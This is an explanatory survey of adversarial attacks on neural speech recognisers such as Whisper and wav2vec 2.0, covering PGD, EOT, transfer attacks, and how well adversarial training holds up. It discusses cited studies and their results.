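# Adversarial training for speech recognition, and how it holds up against adaptive and EOT attacks

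## Speech recognisers, adversarial audio and the measurement of robustness

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) turns recorded speech into text. Voice assistants, dictation software and video captioning depend on it, and nearly all current systems are neural networks. An attacker can ruin the transcript, or replace it with a chosen sentence, by adding quiet, carefully computed noise to a recording, while a human listener still hears the original words. Researchers call such a recording an adversarial example. Adversarial training, which trains the recogniser on these examples, is one of the main defences.

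A recogniser is robust to the extent that its transcripts stay correct under attack. Researchers can't try every possible noise, so they run one attack and report the errors it causes. If the attack fails to find the noises that cause errors, a fragile model gets a good score.

### From waveform to text

A digital recording is a list of numbers called samples, each giving the height of the sound wave at one instant. At 16,000 samples a second, a common rate for speech, ten seconds of audio contains 160,000 samples, usually scaled to between −1 and 1. An attacker who controls the file can alter every sample.

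Older recognisers passed sound through separately trained parts. *Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems for Mission-Critical Applications* (Huynh, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual chain as an acoustic model for speech sounds, a pronunciation model for words, and a language model for plausible word order. Most current systems use one network trained for the whole task. *Too Good to Be True* (2026) lists three common designs: encoders trained with a loss called CTC, transducers, and encoder-decoders with attention. The attack literature relies heavily on two public models, wav2vec 2.0 (a CTC encoder) and Whisper (an attention encoder-decoder).

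wav2vec 2.0 works on the raw waveform. As Baevski, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *wav2vec 2.0*, describe it, a stack of convolutional layers produces one vector, or frame, about every 20 milliseconds. A Transformer then lets each frame draw on the rest of the utterance, and a last layer gives each frame a probability for every character. The network first learns from unlabelled speech by filling in masked stretches, and only afterwards from transcripts.

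Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) introduced Whisper in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*. Whisper starts from a spectrogram, which records the sound's energy in each of 80 frequency bands over 25-millisecond windows spaced 10 milliseconds apart. An encoder processes the spectrogram, and a decoder writes the text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, using both the audio and the tokens it has already written. Radford and colleagues trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio from the internet.

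Each step in both models is differentiable, so training can compute how to change the network's weights to lower its error. An attacker holds the weights fixed and uses the same calculation to find how to change the audio samples to raise the error.

### The two losses an attacker can raise

The "error" in that calculation is a loss: a number that is small when the model gives the correct transcript high probability.

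For wav2vec 2.0 the loss is connectionist temporal classification, or CTC. The network puts out about 50 sets of character probabilities a second, far more than there are letters, and nobody has marked which frame belongs to which letter. CTC gets round this with a blank symbol and a rule for reading the frames: merge repeated symbols, then delete the blanks. Writing "–" for the blank, six frames reading c c – a t t collapse to "cat", and so do c – a a – t. Each such frame-by-frame reading is an alignment. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, set out the probability of a phrase $p$ as the sum over all alignments $\pi$ that collapse to it:

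$$\Pr(p \mid x) = \sum_{\pi \to p} \; \prod_i f(x)^i_{\pi_i}, \qquad L_{\text{CTC}} = -\log \Pr(p \mid x)$$

Here $f(x)^i_{\pi_i}$ is the probability the network assigns to symbol $\pi_i$ at frame $i$. The number of alignments grows exponentially with length, but dynamic programming computes the sum without listing them.

For Whisper the loss is cross-entropy over tokens. The model's probability for a transcript, as *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) writes it, is a product of next-token probabilities, so the loss is a sum:

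$$L_{\text{CE}} = -\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log P(y_n \mid y_{<n}, x)$$

Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, compute this sum with teacher forcing, as training normally does, so the decoder receives the correct earlier tokens at every position, whatever it would have written itself. In real use the decoder receives its own output, so one wrong token can lead to another, an effect the loss doesn't include. Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, suggest that context can also help the model, because Whisper's decoder can use the surrounding words to override a corrupted stretch of sound.

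With either loss, the attacker wants to cause word errors but optimises a proxy, lowering the probability of the correct words. Errors usually increase as that probability falls, but not at a fixed rate.

### FGSM and PGD

An untargeted attack tries to make the recogniser output any wrong transcript, so it raises the loss on the correct one. A targeted attack tries to make it output a particular sentence, so it lowers the loss on that sentence. Both must keep the noise within a perturbation budget, most simply a cap $\epsilon$ on how much any single audio sample may change.

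The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step. It computes the gradient, which says for each sample whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss, and moves every sample by the full $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\big)$$

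The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ clips any sample that differs from its original value by more than $\epsilon$ to the nearest allowed value. For a targeted attack, $y$ is the sentence the attacker wants the recogniser to output, and the plus sign becomes a minus.

PGD should be a stronger attack than FGSM, and usually is. Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*, ran both with $\epsilon$ = 0.01. On DeepSpeech 2, an older CTC model, FGSM gave a word error rate of 77.9% and seven steps of PGD gave 97.5%. On a Transformer encoder-decoder, however, FGSM gave 65.3% and PGD only 22.6%. Seven steps of $\epsilon/5$ can carry a sample to the edge of the budget, so PGD could have reached the noise that FGSM found, and its low figure reflects a failed search. Testing with PGD alone would have made this model look fairly robust. When they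 retrained it without label smoothing (a common training setting that keeps a network from becoming overconfident), PGD rose to 58.6% and FGSM fell to 22.2%.

### Counting the damage

Word error rate (WER) compares the model's output with the correct transcript:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

$S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and $N$ is the number of words in the correct transcript. If the speaker says "turn the lights off" and the model writes "turn the light of day", there are two substitutions and one insertion for four spoken words, so the WER is 75%. WER can exceed 100% because the number of insertions is unlimited. The highest WER that Żelasko and colleagues report is 485.7%, from a model that must have written several times as many words as the speaker said.

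How WER is computed matters when comparing papers. Plain WER counts harmless formatting differences as errors, and Radford and colleagues saw it drop by up to 50% on some datasets once they standardised the text. For the same attack, Xie and colleagues report a WER of 35.6% when they pool all the words in the test set and 49.6% when they average over sentences. For targeted attacks, researchers also compute WER against the attacker's target sentence, in which case a low WER means the attack worked.

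### Why a transcript is harder to pin down than a label

Most of the theory of adversarial examples comes from image classification, where the model outputs a single label and an attack either changes it or fails. A speech recogniser outputs a sequence of words, which gives an untargeted attacker more opportunities. Every wrong word counts as an error, and after causing one, the attacker can still cause others elsewhere in the transcript.

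Longer transcripts make targeted attacks harder, because the whole sequence has to match the attacker's target. In *Watch What You Pretrain For*, Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022) compare the 10 labels in a standard image benchmark with the roughly 10²⁶ possible sequences of five English words. Carlini and Wagner still made DeepSpeech output exactly the phrase they had chosen for every pair of recording and target they tried, with up to 5,000 optimisation steps per recording. They found that each extra character in the target required about 0.1 decibels more noise.

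Targeted attacks on Whisper took more effort than untargeted ones in Olivier and Raj's *There is more than one kind of robustness* (2022). On the medium-sized model, the untargeted attack took 200 steps and about 2 minutes per utterance, while the targeted attack took 2,000 steps and about 25 minutes. The targeted attack worked well only after they gave extra weight to the first token, which was unusually hard to change.

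Untargeted attacks have a practical advantage for testing defences because they take little enough computation to run on a thousand recordings. Carlini and Wagner thought such attacks on speech mostly uninteresting, since an attacker gains little by turning a word into a misspelling. That reasoning is fair for a single misspelling but less convincing when a third or more of the words are wrong.

### Budgets, and how to convert between them

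Researchers state the perturbation budget either as a cap $\epsilon$ on the change to each audio sample or as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) in decibels. SNR is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of speech power to noise power, so a higher SNR means quieter noise relative to the speech.

Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026), in *TransferBreaker*, require at least 27 dB and turn that into a cap per sample. A ratio of 27 dB means that the speech has 10^2.7, or about 501, times the power of the noise. Power goes with the square of amplitude, so in amplitude the ratio is the square root of 501, about 22.4. The cap is therefore

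$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{P(x)}{10^{2.7}}} \approx \frac{\text{RMS}(x)}{22.4}$$

where $P(x)$ is the mean of the squared samples and RMS, the root-mean-square level, is its square root. Speech with an RMS level of 0.05 gets a cap of about 0.0022 per sample. A recording ten times quieter gets 0.00022. If the noise sits at the cap on every sample, the SNR is exactly 27 dB, and any gentler noise gives a higher one.

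Prescott and colleagues instead use the same $\epsilon$ for every recording, after scaling each one so that its loudest sample reaches 1. For speech at the same RMS level of 0.05, their $\epsilon$ of 0.001 guarantees an SNR of at least 34 dB, while their largest, 0.02, guarantees only 8 dB.

Neither unit measures what people hear. As a rough guide, Olivier and Raj (2022) say in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* that noise at an SNR of 20 dB doesn't disturb comprehension, and that it becomes imperceptible somewhere between 30 and 40 dB. Older decibel figures may not be comparable with these. Carlini and Wagner compared the loudest sample of the noise with the loudest sample of the speech, so their average of −31 dB is not an SNR of 31 dB.

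### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target model's parameters and computes gradients on the model itself. This is the usual setting for testing a defence.

An attacker without that access can compute the noise on another model and play it to the target, which is called a transfer attack. How well this works depends on how closely the two models are related. Many organisations privately fine-tune a public model such as Whisper, so the public original is the obvious model to compute the noise on. Nafez and colleagues point out that an attacker who also knows how the owner defended the model can apply the same defence to a copy trained on the attacker's own data. The better this copy, called a surrogate, imitates the target, the closer the attack comes to white-box strength.

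Adversarial audio transfers unreliably between unrelated recognisers. Earlier work on DeepSpeech 2 found that targeted attacks failed to transfer even between models that differed only in their random initialisation. Olivier and colleagues then showed that targeted attacks can transfer between models with self-supervised pretraining, the fill-in-the-gap kind that wav2vec 2.0 uses. They optimised noise on two such models, at an SNR of about 30 dB, and tested it on twelve others. The best targeted success rate, the share of the attacker's sentence that appeared in the transcript, was 81%. It stayed below 8% on the four models without such pretraining, though the same noise still raised their WER to between 63% and 91%. They argue that self-supervised models learn more of the same features, and that an attack with a demanding target needs many shared features to transfer. A small experiment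 supports this explanation: attacks that aimed only to put the word "But" at the start of the transcript transferred 18% of the time even between models trained from scratch.

More recent results show a similar limit on transfer between models. Xie and colleagues trained a noise generator against wav2vec 2.0. At its most effective setting, it raised the WER of HuBERT, a closely related model, from about 2% to 19%. On Whisper-small, WER stayed within about 1.5 points of the clean 4%. We can infer little from this about how Whisper-small would perform against noise computed on Whisper-small itself.

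Attackers also differ in how much of the speech they know. Xie and colleagues' generator attacks live speech, so it has only the words spoken so far and a language model's guess at what comes next. It still raised the WER of wav2vec 2.0 to 35.6%, while PGD, given the whole recording and the correct transcript, reached 17.0% under the same SNR limit. They credit the language model's forecasts for this result. But PGD could have found the same noise as the generator, so the gap is at least as much evidence of a weak PGD run, or of a loss that tracks word errors poorly.

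An attacker who knows the model may not know the defence. A fixed attack does not account for any defence around the recogniser, while an adaptive attack optimises against the whole defended system. If the defence makes random choices, an adaptive attack can average over them, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT).

### What an undefended model suffers

Prescott and colleagues measured a baseline by attacking the base versions of Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 on 1,000 utterances from LibriSpeech, a standard collection of read English audiobooks. They used untargeted white-box PGD from a random start, with 100 steps of size $\epsilon/40$. As a control, they added random noise capped at the same $\epsilon$.

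| $\epsilon$ | Whisper, random noise | Whisper, PGD | wav2vec 2.0, random noise | wav2vec 2.0, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 5.25% | – | 3.94% | – |
| 0.0001 | 5.28% | 6.75% | 3.89% | 5.77% |
| 0.001 | 5.21% | 38.46% | 3.89% | 10.06% |
| 0.005 | 5.51% | 76.78% | 4.02% | 17.38% |
| 0.01 | 5.60% | 82.09% | 4.43% | 23.23% |
| 0.02 | 6.14% | 95.52% | 5.23% | 34.12% |

At $\epsilon$ = 0.001, random noise has no measurable effect on either model, while PGD multiplies Whisper's errors by seven and wav2vec 2.0's by about two and a half. Almost all of the harm therefore comes from how the noise is arranged rather than how loud it is.

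Whisper's developers stressed how well it coped with noisy and unfamiliar audio. Soon after its release in 2022, Olivier and Raj tested whether this extended to adversarial noise. Under white noise as loud as the speech, the multilingual Whisper-small had a WER of 52%, against 89% for a similar-sized model trained only on LibriSpeech. Under PGD at 35 dB, this advantage almost disappeared, with WERs of 75% and 76%.

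Evidence from other studies suggests that wav2vec 2.0 is not the sturdier design, despite its results in the table. Olivier and Raj's comparison of architectures found encoder-decoders harder to attack with PGD than CTC encoders. They suspected that unhelpful gradients partly explained this, since a stronger targeted attack succeeded on every recording they tried against the Transformer encoder-decoder. In *Watch What You Pretrain For*, transferred noise at a barely audible 30 dB gave wav2vec 2.0 base a WER of at least 100%. Prescott and colleagues' white-box attack reached only 34% on a model of the same type, with noise loud enough to degrade the sound badly. The test recordings and training details differ, but a gap that size suggests that 100 steps of PGD on the CTC loss miss much of the possible damage, so the wav2vec 2.0 column is better read as a minimum for the WER an attack can cause.

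## How adversarial training is applied to a speech recogniser

Ordinary training adjusts a recogniser's weights to make the loss small on each recording as it stands. Adversarial training aims for a small loss on the worst version of each recording that the perturbation budget allows. The usual statement of this goal comes from image classification and nests one problem inside another:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big) \Big]$$

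$L$ is the recogniser's usual loss, either CTC or cross-entropy, $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, and $\delta$ is the noise. The expectation averages over the training recordings $x$ and their transcripts $y$, and the condition under the "max" is the perturbation budget. The attacker solves the inner maximisation to find the noise that raises the loss most, and the defender solves the outer minimisation to find weights that keep the loss low even with that noise.

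Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so training uses the noise that a particular attack finds. If the attack misses a harmful noise, the network is never trained on it, and the training loss is lower than the true worst-case loss.

### One training step

Nafez and colleagues ran this procedure in 2026 on several Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 models, as a baseline for a defence of their own. They started from pretrained public models, which makes it adversarial fine-tuning. One update goes like this:

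1. Draw a small batch of recordings with their transcripts (four at a time for Whisper-medium).
2. Hold the weights fixed and run PGD on each recording. The attack takes ten steps of $\epsilon/4$. The direction of a step depends on the current gradient and on a fading sum of the earlier ones, known as momentum, which keeps the attack from zigzagging.
3. Compute the loss on the clean recordings and on the attacked ones, both against the correct transcript, and add the two with a chosen weighting.
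4. Treat the noise as a constant, compute how the total loss depends on the weights, and update them.

The noise is then out of date, because it was computed for weights that have just changed. When the same recording comes up again, the attack computes new noise from scratch. This distinguishes adversarial training from adding a fixed library of noises to the training data.

### Choices in the design

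The noise can be added to the waveform or to features computed from it, such as a spectrogram. Using features is convenient when a separate program computes them before the network runs, as in many older recognisers. But an attacker has to deliver sound, and some changes to a spectrogram can't be produced by any recording. Its windows overlap, so neighbouring columns share audio samples, and it may be impossible to change one column alone. Training on features therefore includes some inputs that can't occur, and a limit on the change to the features doesn't set an equivalent limit on the change to the audio. For a model like Whisper, the gradient can be computed back through the spectrogram to the waveform.

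Using more attack steps finds noise closer to the worst case but takes longer. FGSM is the fastest option because it takes only one step. In *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, Olivier and Raj (2021) wrote that FGSM training was not nearly as robust as PGD training, but they were commenting on earlier work and did not compare the two themselves.

The noise budget in training doesn't have to match the one in testing. Nafez and colleagues trained at an SNR of 22 dB and tested at 27 dB, so the training budget was about 1.8 times as large. They argue that training noise doesn't have to be inaudible, and that the larger budget makes up for the shorter attack used in training, which ran for 10 steps instead of the 50 in testing.

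Results also depend on how heavily training weights attacked audio relative to clean audio. Nafez and colleagues tested their own defence with attacked audio weighted two, four and six times as heavily as clean audio. On Polish speech, Whisper-medium's clean WER was 11.5%, 12.0% and 13.2% respectively, and its WER under attack was 25.9%, 24.2% and 24.8%. The sixfold weighting was therefore worse than the fourfold weighting on both clean and attacked audio.

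Finally, adversarial training can begin immediately or after some ordinary training. Attacks can't lower a network's accuracy much if it can't yet transcribe clean speech, and its gradients at that stage are a poor guide to its later weaknesses. Starting from a pretrained model avoids this.

### Adversarial training as a penalty on the gradient

For small budgets, a short derivation shows what this training does to the network. Write $g_i$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to audio sample $i$. If the noise is small enough, the loss changes almost linearly:

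$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

The attacker can choose each $\delta_i$ anywhere between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. The best choice is the extreme value with the same sign as $g_i$, so that every term adds to the loss:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \epsilon \sum_i |g_i| = L(x) + \epsilon\,\|\nabla_x L\|_1$$

Putting this back into the outer problem gives

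$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,L(x) + \epsilon\,\|\nabla_x L\|_1\,\big]$$

Training still requires the network to transcribe clean speech, but adds a penalty proportional to the total size of its input gradient. If each audio sample has little influence on the loss, small changes to the samples can't do much damage.

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) derived this result for a general choice of budget in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. They also showed that training on half clean and half attacked data gives a penalty of weight $\epsilon/2$. By the same algebra, weighting attacked audio four to one over clean audio gives $0.8\epsilon$. In this approximation, raising the share of attacked audio has the same effect as raising the budget.

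The derivation also shows why adversarial noise does so much more damage than random noise of the same loudness. Suppose a ten-second recording has 160,000 samples, each with a gradient of size $g$, and $\epsilon$ is 0.001. The attacker's noise raises the loss by 160,000 × 0.001 × $g$, or 160$g$. With random signs, most of the terms cancel, and the typical change is only 0.001 × √160,000 × $g$, or 0.4$g$. Real gradients vary from sample to sample, but a gap of several hundredfold fits the difference between random noise and PGD that Prescott and colleagues measured on Whisper at this budget.

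### Where the approximation breaks down

The linear formula is exact only for vanishingly small noise. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues acknowledge that higher-order terms could dominate at realistic noise sizes. To check, they trained some small image classifiers with the gradient penalty and others on attacked images, including images attacked with PGD. Both methods produced almost the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability. The test attacks changed each pixel by at most 0.5% of its range.

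Nafez and colleagues cite this result to justify the linear analysis for speech at 27 dB, but an image experiment is weak evidence about speech, and they trained with even louder noise. If the loss were linear across the budget, FGSM would find the worst noise in one step and PGD could not improve on it. On DeepSpeech 2, however, Żelasko and colleagues found PGD clearly stronger than FGSM, so the loss is far from linear at $\epsilon$ = 0.01. That cap is several times what 27 dB allows for speech of ordinary loudness, so the approximation may still be reasonable for quieter noise.

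A network trained against a single-step attack can lower its training loss by shrinking its gradients, as the derivation suggests. It can also do so by curving the loss surface so that the gradient at the clean recording no longer points towards the harmful noise. That noise still exists, but the attack steps in the wrong direction and misses it, which is called gradient masking. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin, Martens and colleagues, 2019) describes models whose loss is so non-linear near the training examples that gradient attacks fail although adversarial examples remain. Masking is less effective against attacks with many steps, because they recompute the gradient at each step.

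When adversarial training works properly, it makes the loss surface less curved. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, found a large reduction in curvature for image classifiers. The linear approximation of the loss should therefore be more accurate for a network that has become robust than for one that only looks robust.

Gradients that are small on the training data can still be large on new data. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that even after PGD training, gradients were much larger on test images than on training images. A recogniser fine-tuned on a few dozen hours of speech could easily have the same problem with new speakers.

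### Three early systems

The first attempts to train speech recognisers on adversarial examples mostly aimed to make them robust to ordinary noise. In *Training Augmentation with Adversarial Examples for Robust Speech Recognition*, Sun, Yeh and colleagues (2018) used an older kind of recogniser, in which a convolutional network assigned each short stretch of audio to a speech sound. For every batch, they updated the network on the clean features, used FGSM to move each feature value up or down by a fixed $\epsilon$, and then updated the network again on the altered features with the same labels.

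They tested the network on Aurora-4, a set of read newspaper sentences with added background noise and a change of microphone. The average WER fell from 11.05% to 9.49%. Most of the improvement came from the hardest recordings, with both noise and a different microphone, where WER fell from 18.11% to 14.75%. On clean recordings from the original microphone, WER rose slightly, from 3.21% to 3.51%. On CHiME-4, which includes speech recorded in buses, cafés and streets, WER on the real recordings fell from 30.55% to 28.82%.

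A control experiment shows that the direction of the noise mattered. Sun and colleagues combined their method with a second technique, which trains a network given noisy speech to imitate one given the clean version. The second technique alone gave a word error rate of 9.70% on Aurora-4. Adding FGSM noise lowered this to 8.50%, while random noise of the same size lowered it only to 9.48%. Sun and colleagues never attacked the trained network, so the results show how it handles noisy rooms and unfamiliar microphones, but not how it would handle an attack.

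In *Audio Adversarial Examples for Robust Hybrid CTC/Attention Speech Recognition*, Kürzinger, Chavez Rosas and colleagues (2020) attacked a recogniser with one encoder feeding both a CTC output and an attention decoder. They combined noise computed from each. For the decoder, they took gradients for overlapping windows of four tokens, scaled them to the same size and added them, because they worried that a gradient for the whole sentence would dilute noise aimed at a particular word.

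Training ran for ten epochs, or passes through the data, and the first five used no attacks. After that, training examples were attacked with a probability of 5%, using a single step of random size between 0 and 0.3 so that the network would not adapt to one size of noise. The attack was computed against the network's own transcript instead of the correct one to avoid label leaking, a problem in which single-step noise built from the correct transcript can follow such a regular pattern that the network learns to read the answer from it.

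The test data came from TED-LIUM, a collection of recorded talks. With the same decoding settings for both models, the WERs were:

| Test audio | Baseline | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| Original recordings | 18.6% | 16.5% |
| White noise at 30 dB | 21.3% | 18.7% |
| White noise at 5 dB | 68.3% | 65.8% |
| Single-step attack | 89.9% | 58.6% |

The large drop under attack is weak evidence of security. The test applied the same kind of single-step attack used in training to the features, and Kürzinger and colleagues concede that such noise can't be turned back into sound. They didn't try PGD or an attack designed around the defence. The baseline was also a different network, with 50 million parameters compared with the trained model's 14 million, so some of the improvement in every row could come from the architecture.

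*Robust Automatic Speech Recognition via WavAugment Guided Phoneme Adversarial Training* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced WAPAT, which adds the noise deeper inside the recogniser. The first part of the network, which is kept frozen, turns audio into a representation of phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language. WAPAT adds noise of at most 0.01 to each value of this representation and trains the later layers on the result. The attack takes one step from a random starting point and uses a second version of the recording, altered by a change of pitch, added noise, echo or something similar. The noise is chosen to raise the CTC loss and to have a similar effect on the network's predictions for both versions, which should make it less specific to one recording.

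Qi and colleagues fine-tuned on 100 hours of LibriSpeech and tested on eight other collections, including meetings, business calls and noisy recordings. Adversarial training lowered the average WER from 36.47% to 32.58%. Noise in phoneme space without the guiding recordings lowered it only to 35.18%, while ordinary training on the altered recordings lowered it to 34.18%. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from the variety of the alterations. Noise sizes of 0.005 and 0.015 both gave worse averages than 0.01.

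Like Sun and colleagues, they measured accuracy on unfamiliar audio and ran no attack. WAPAT may not do well against one, because an attacker changes the waveform, which then passes through the frozen first part of the network. The training does not limit how far a small change in the waveform can move the phoneme representation, so the movement could easily exceed 0.01.

### The cost

Each PGD step needs a forward pass to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute its gradient. A ten-step attack therefore adds 20 passes to an update that would otherwise need two. Training on the attacked audio takes two more, for a total of 24, twelve times the usual number. Training time rose only about sevenfold in Nafez and colleagues' measurements, partly because the attack's backward passes don't have to compute gradients for the weights.

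For years, slow training was a standard objection to using adversarial training on speech. Olivier and Raj wrote in 2021 that adversarial training was already slow for classifiers and harder still for speech, where strong attacks take much longer to compute. Pizarro, Kolossa and Fisher (2023) argued in *DistriBlock* that no training run can cover every kind of attack, which they saw as a major limitation on the large, varied datasets common in speech research. They proposed detecting attacks instead.

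Most laboratories could not run Whisper's original training with seven times the computation. Nafez and colleagues started from the pretrained model, so the sevenfold increase applied only to fine-tuning on about 30 hours of speech, less than a twenty-thousandth of what Whisper's developers used. Four epochs of standard adversarial fine-tuning on Whisper-medium took about half a day on one consumer graphics card. The extra computation is still an obstacle to training a large recogniser from scratch, but it no longer rules out the method for an organisation that adapts a public model to its own language or subject.

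More computing time doesn't necessarily make a model much more robust. When Nafez and colleagues doubled the fine-tuning to eight epochs, Whisper-medium's WER on Polish under attacks transferred from the public model fell only from 44.0% to 41.5%. Pizarro and colleagues' point about coverage still applies when training takes less computing time, because it can still prepare the network for the wrong attack.

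### The effect on clean speech

Adversarial training usually makes a recogniser somewhat worse on clean speech. In the best-controlled comparison, Nafez and colleagues fine-tuned the same models on the same recordings with and without attacks. Averaged over four models and three languages, WER on clean speech was 16.4% after ordinary fine-tuning and 20.3% after adversarial fine-tuning.

The gradient penalty may explain this, because it discourages strong responses to faint details in the sound, and a recogniser may need such responses to tell similar words apart. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues saw something similar in image classifiers, whose gradients grew considerably as they gained the last few points of accuracy.

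*Beyond Waveform Robustness* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared Whisper-small with four adversarially trained versions. On clean English speech, WER rose from 4.75% to 5.70–5.86%. On Mandarin, the character error rate fell from 6.29% to 5.22–5.87%. But the defended Mandarin models were trained on the full Mandarin training set, while the undefended one appears to have been trained only on the smaller development set. The extra Mandarin speech alone could account for the improvement.

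Qi and colleagues argue that the loss of accuracy on clean speech is avoidable. They cite research on text and images where adversarial training improved both accuracy and robustness, as long as the attacked examples stayed close to the distribution of natural ones. Arbitrary noise in a waveform doesn't sound like anything a speaker would produce. They suggest that a small shift in phoneme space is more like natural variation in pronunciation, so learning to handle it shouldn't interfere with ordinary recognition.

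Their clean results are consistent with this. On the easier LibriSpeech test set, WER was 3.34% without adversarial training and 3.32% with WAPAT, and on the harder one it fell from 7.38% to 7.28%. However, Sun and colleagues' method, which adds single-step noise to the waveform, also did almost no harm in the same comparison, with WERs of 3.36% and 7.36%. The experiment therefore gives little reason to credit the phoneme space for WAPAT's clean accuracy. Perhaps neither method made training hard enough to reduce clean accuracy. Testing the argument would require a strong attack on both models, to see whether WAPAT keeps its clean accuracy at a level of robustness where waveform training loses some.

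## What EOT adds to an attack, and when it should lower a score

PGD calculates how small changes to a recording affect the loss. This is enough if the recogniser receives exactly that audio and processes it in the same way. But a defender may add random noise to each recording before transcribing it, and an attacker who plays the audio through a loudspeaker can't know how the room will alter it. A perturbation tuned to one version of the sound often fails on another, so expectation over transformation (EOT) is used to find one that works well on average across versions.

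### The definition and its estimator

Let $t$ be a random change to the audio, such as an echo, drawn from a distribution $T$ that the attacker chooses. An untargeted EOT attack tries to solve

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\, L\big(f(t(x+\delta)),\, y\big) \,\big]$$

Nobody can run the recogniser on every possible echo. But the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it from $n$ random draws:

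$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x L\big(f(t_i(x+\delta)),\, y\big)$$

The rest of the attack is ordinary PGD, with $\hat{g}$ in place of the single gradient and $n$ new transformations drawn at each step. Each step therefore takes $n$ times as much computation. If the randomness is in the network instead of the audio, the same formula applies, with each $t_i$ standing for one random run of the network.

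### Rooms, random defences and rough losses

EOT was developed to make attacks work in the physical world. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues computed a surface pattern for a model turtle by averaging over simulated viewpoints, lighting and camera noise, then printed the turtle. An image classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs and a turtle in two.

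Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, did the same for sound by simulating rooms. For each room, software computes an impulse response, which describes how a click would echo on its way to the microphone. Applying it to a recording gives the sound that the microphone would pick up. They used 1,000 random rooms for the optimisation and 100 others for testing. In the test rooms, targeted noise computed without the simulated rooms never produced the attacker's sentence, while noise computed with EOT did so 63% of the time. That is about twice the 31% of unattacked sentences that the recogniser got completely right in those rooms. But EOT also made the noise audible to listeners in every recording, and the attack still didn't fully work through a real loudspeaker and microphone.

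An EOT attack is limited by the transformations it includes. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi, 2023) made eight copies of the audio at every step, each with a freshly generated room response, and also added background noise and a random delay at the start. Many recognisers cut sound into short windows, and a re-recorded file won't line up with the same windows as the original, so without random delays the adversarial noise can come to depend on one alignment.

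When a defence is randomised, an attacker using EOT averages gradients over the defence's random choices. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used EOT against several randomised image defences in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). One of these defences switched off random units in the network, and its designers had tested it only against an attack that took a single gradient step. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner averaged ten gradients per step and fixed a numerical fault that made the gradients explode, which reduced the classifier's robust accuracy to 0%.

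Another defence resized and padded each image at random. Its designers reported 32.8% accuracy against an attack that used a small, fixed set of resizing and padding patterns, and they dismissed an attack over many more patterns as computationally impossible. EOT doesn't need to enumerate the patterns because it draws new ones at each step, and it reduced accuracy to 0%. The designers' attack had overfitted to its fixed set.

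In 2021, Olivier and Raj attacked a speech recogniser defended by random noise, averaging 16 gradients per step. At 35 dB, the averaging raised the recogniser's WER from 29% to 34%.

Averaging can also help when nothing in the system is random. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) studied an image classifier whose layers kept only their largest outputs and set the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the input altered which outputs were kept, so the loss had many small plateaus with sudden jumps between them. The gradient was correct on each plateau but gave no information about the next one. PGD with 400 steps found adversarial examples mostly by luck.

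Tramèr and colleagues then averaged the gradient over 20,000 slightly shifted copies of the image at each step. This gives the slope of a blurred version of the loss, in which the jumps largely cancel:

$$L_\sigma(x+\delta) = \mathbb{E}_{u \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\,\sigma^2 I)}\big[L(f(x+\delta+u),\, y)\big]$$

The attack reduced the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained version of the classifier from a reported 50.0% to 0.16%. It needed 100 steps, or 2 million gradients, for each image. The arithmetic is the same as in EOT, but the attack uses the shifts $u$ only to find a direction, and the final image goes to the classifier without them.

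### How many samples are enough?

PGD uses only the sign of each gradient, so noise in the estimate weakens the attack when it flips a sign. Suppose the true gradient for one audio sample is 0.1, and the randomness in the system adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging $n$ draws reduces that standard deviation to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the chance of getting the right sign is $\Phi(0.1\sqrt{n})$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

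| Draws per step | Chance of the right sign | Average progress, compared with an exact gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 8% |
| 10 | 62% | 25% |
| 100 | 84% | 68% |
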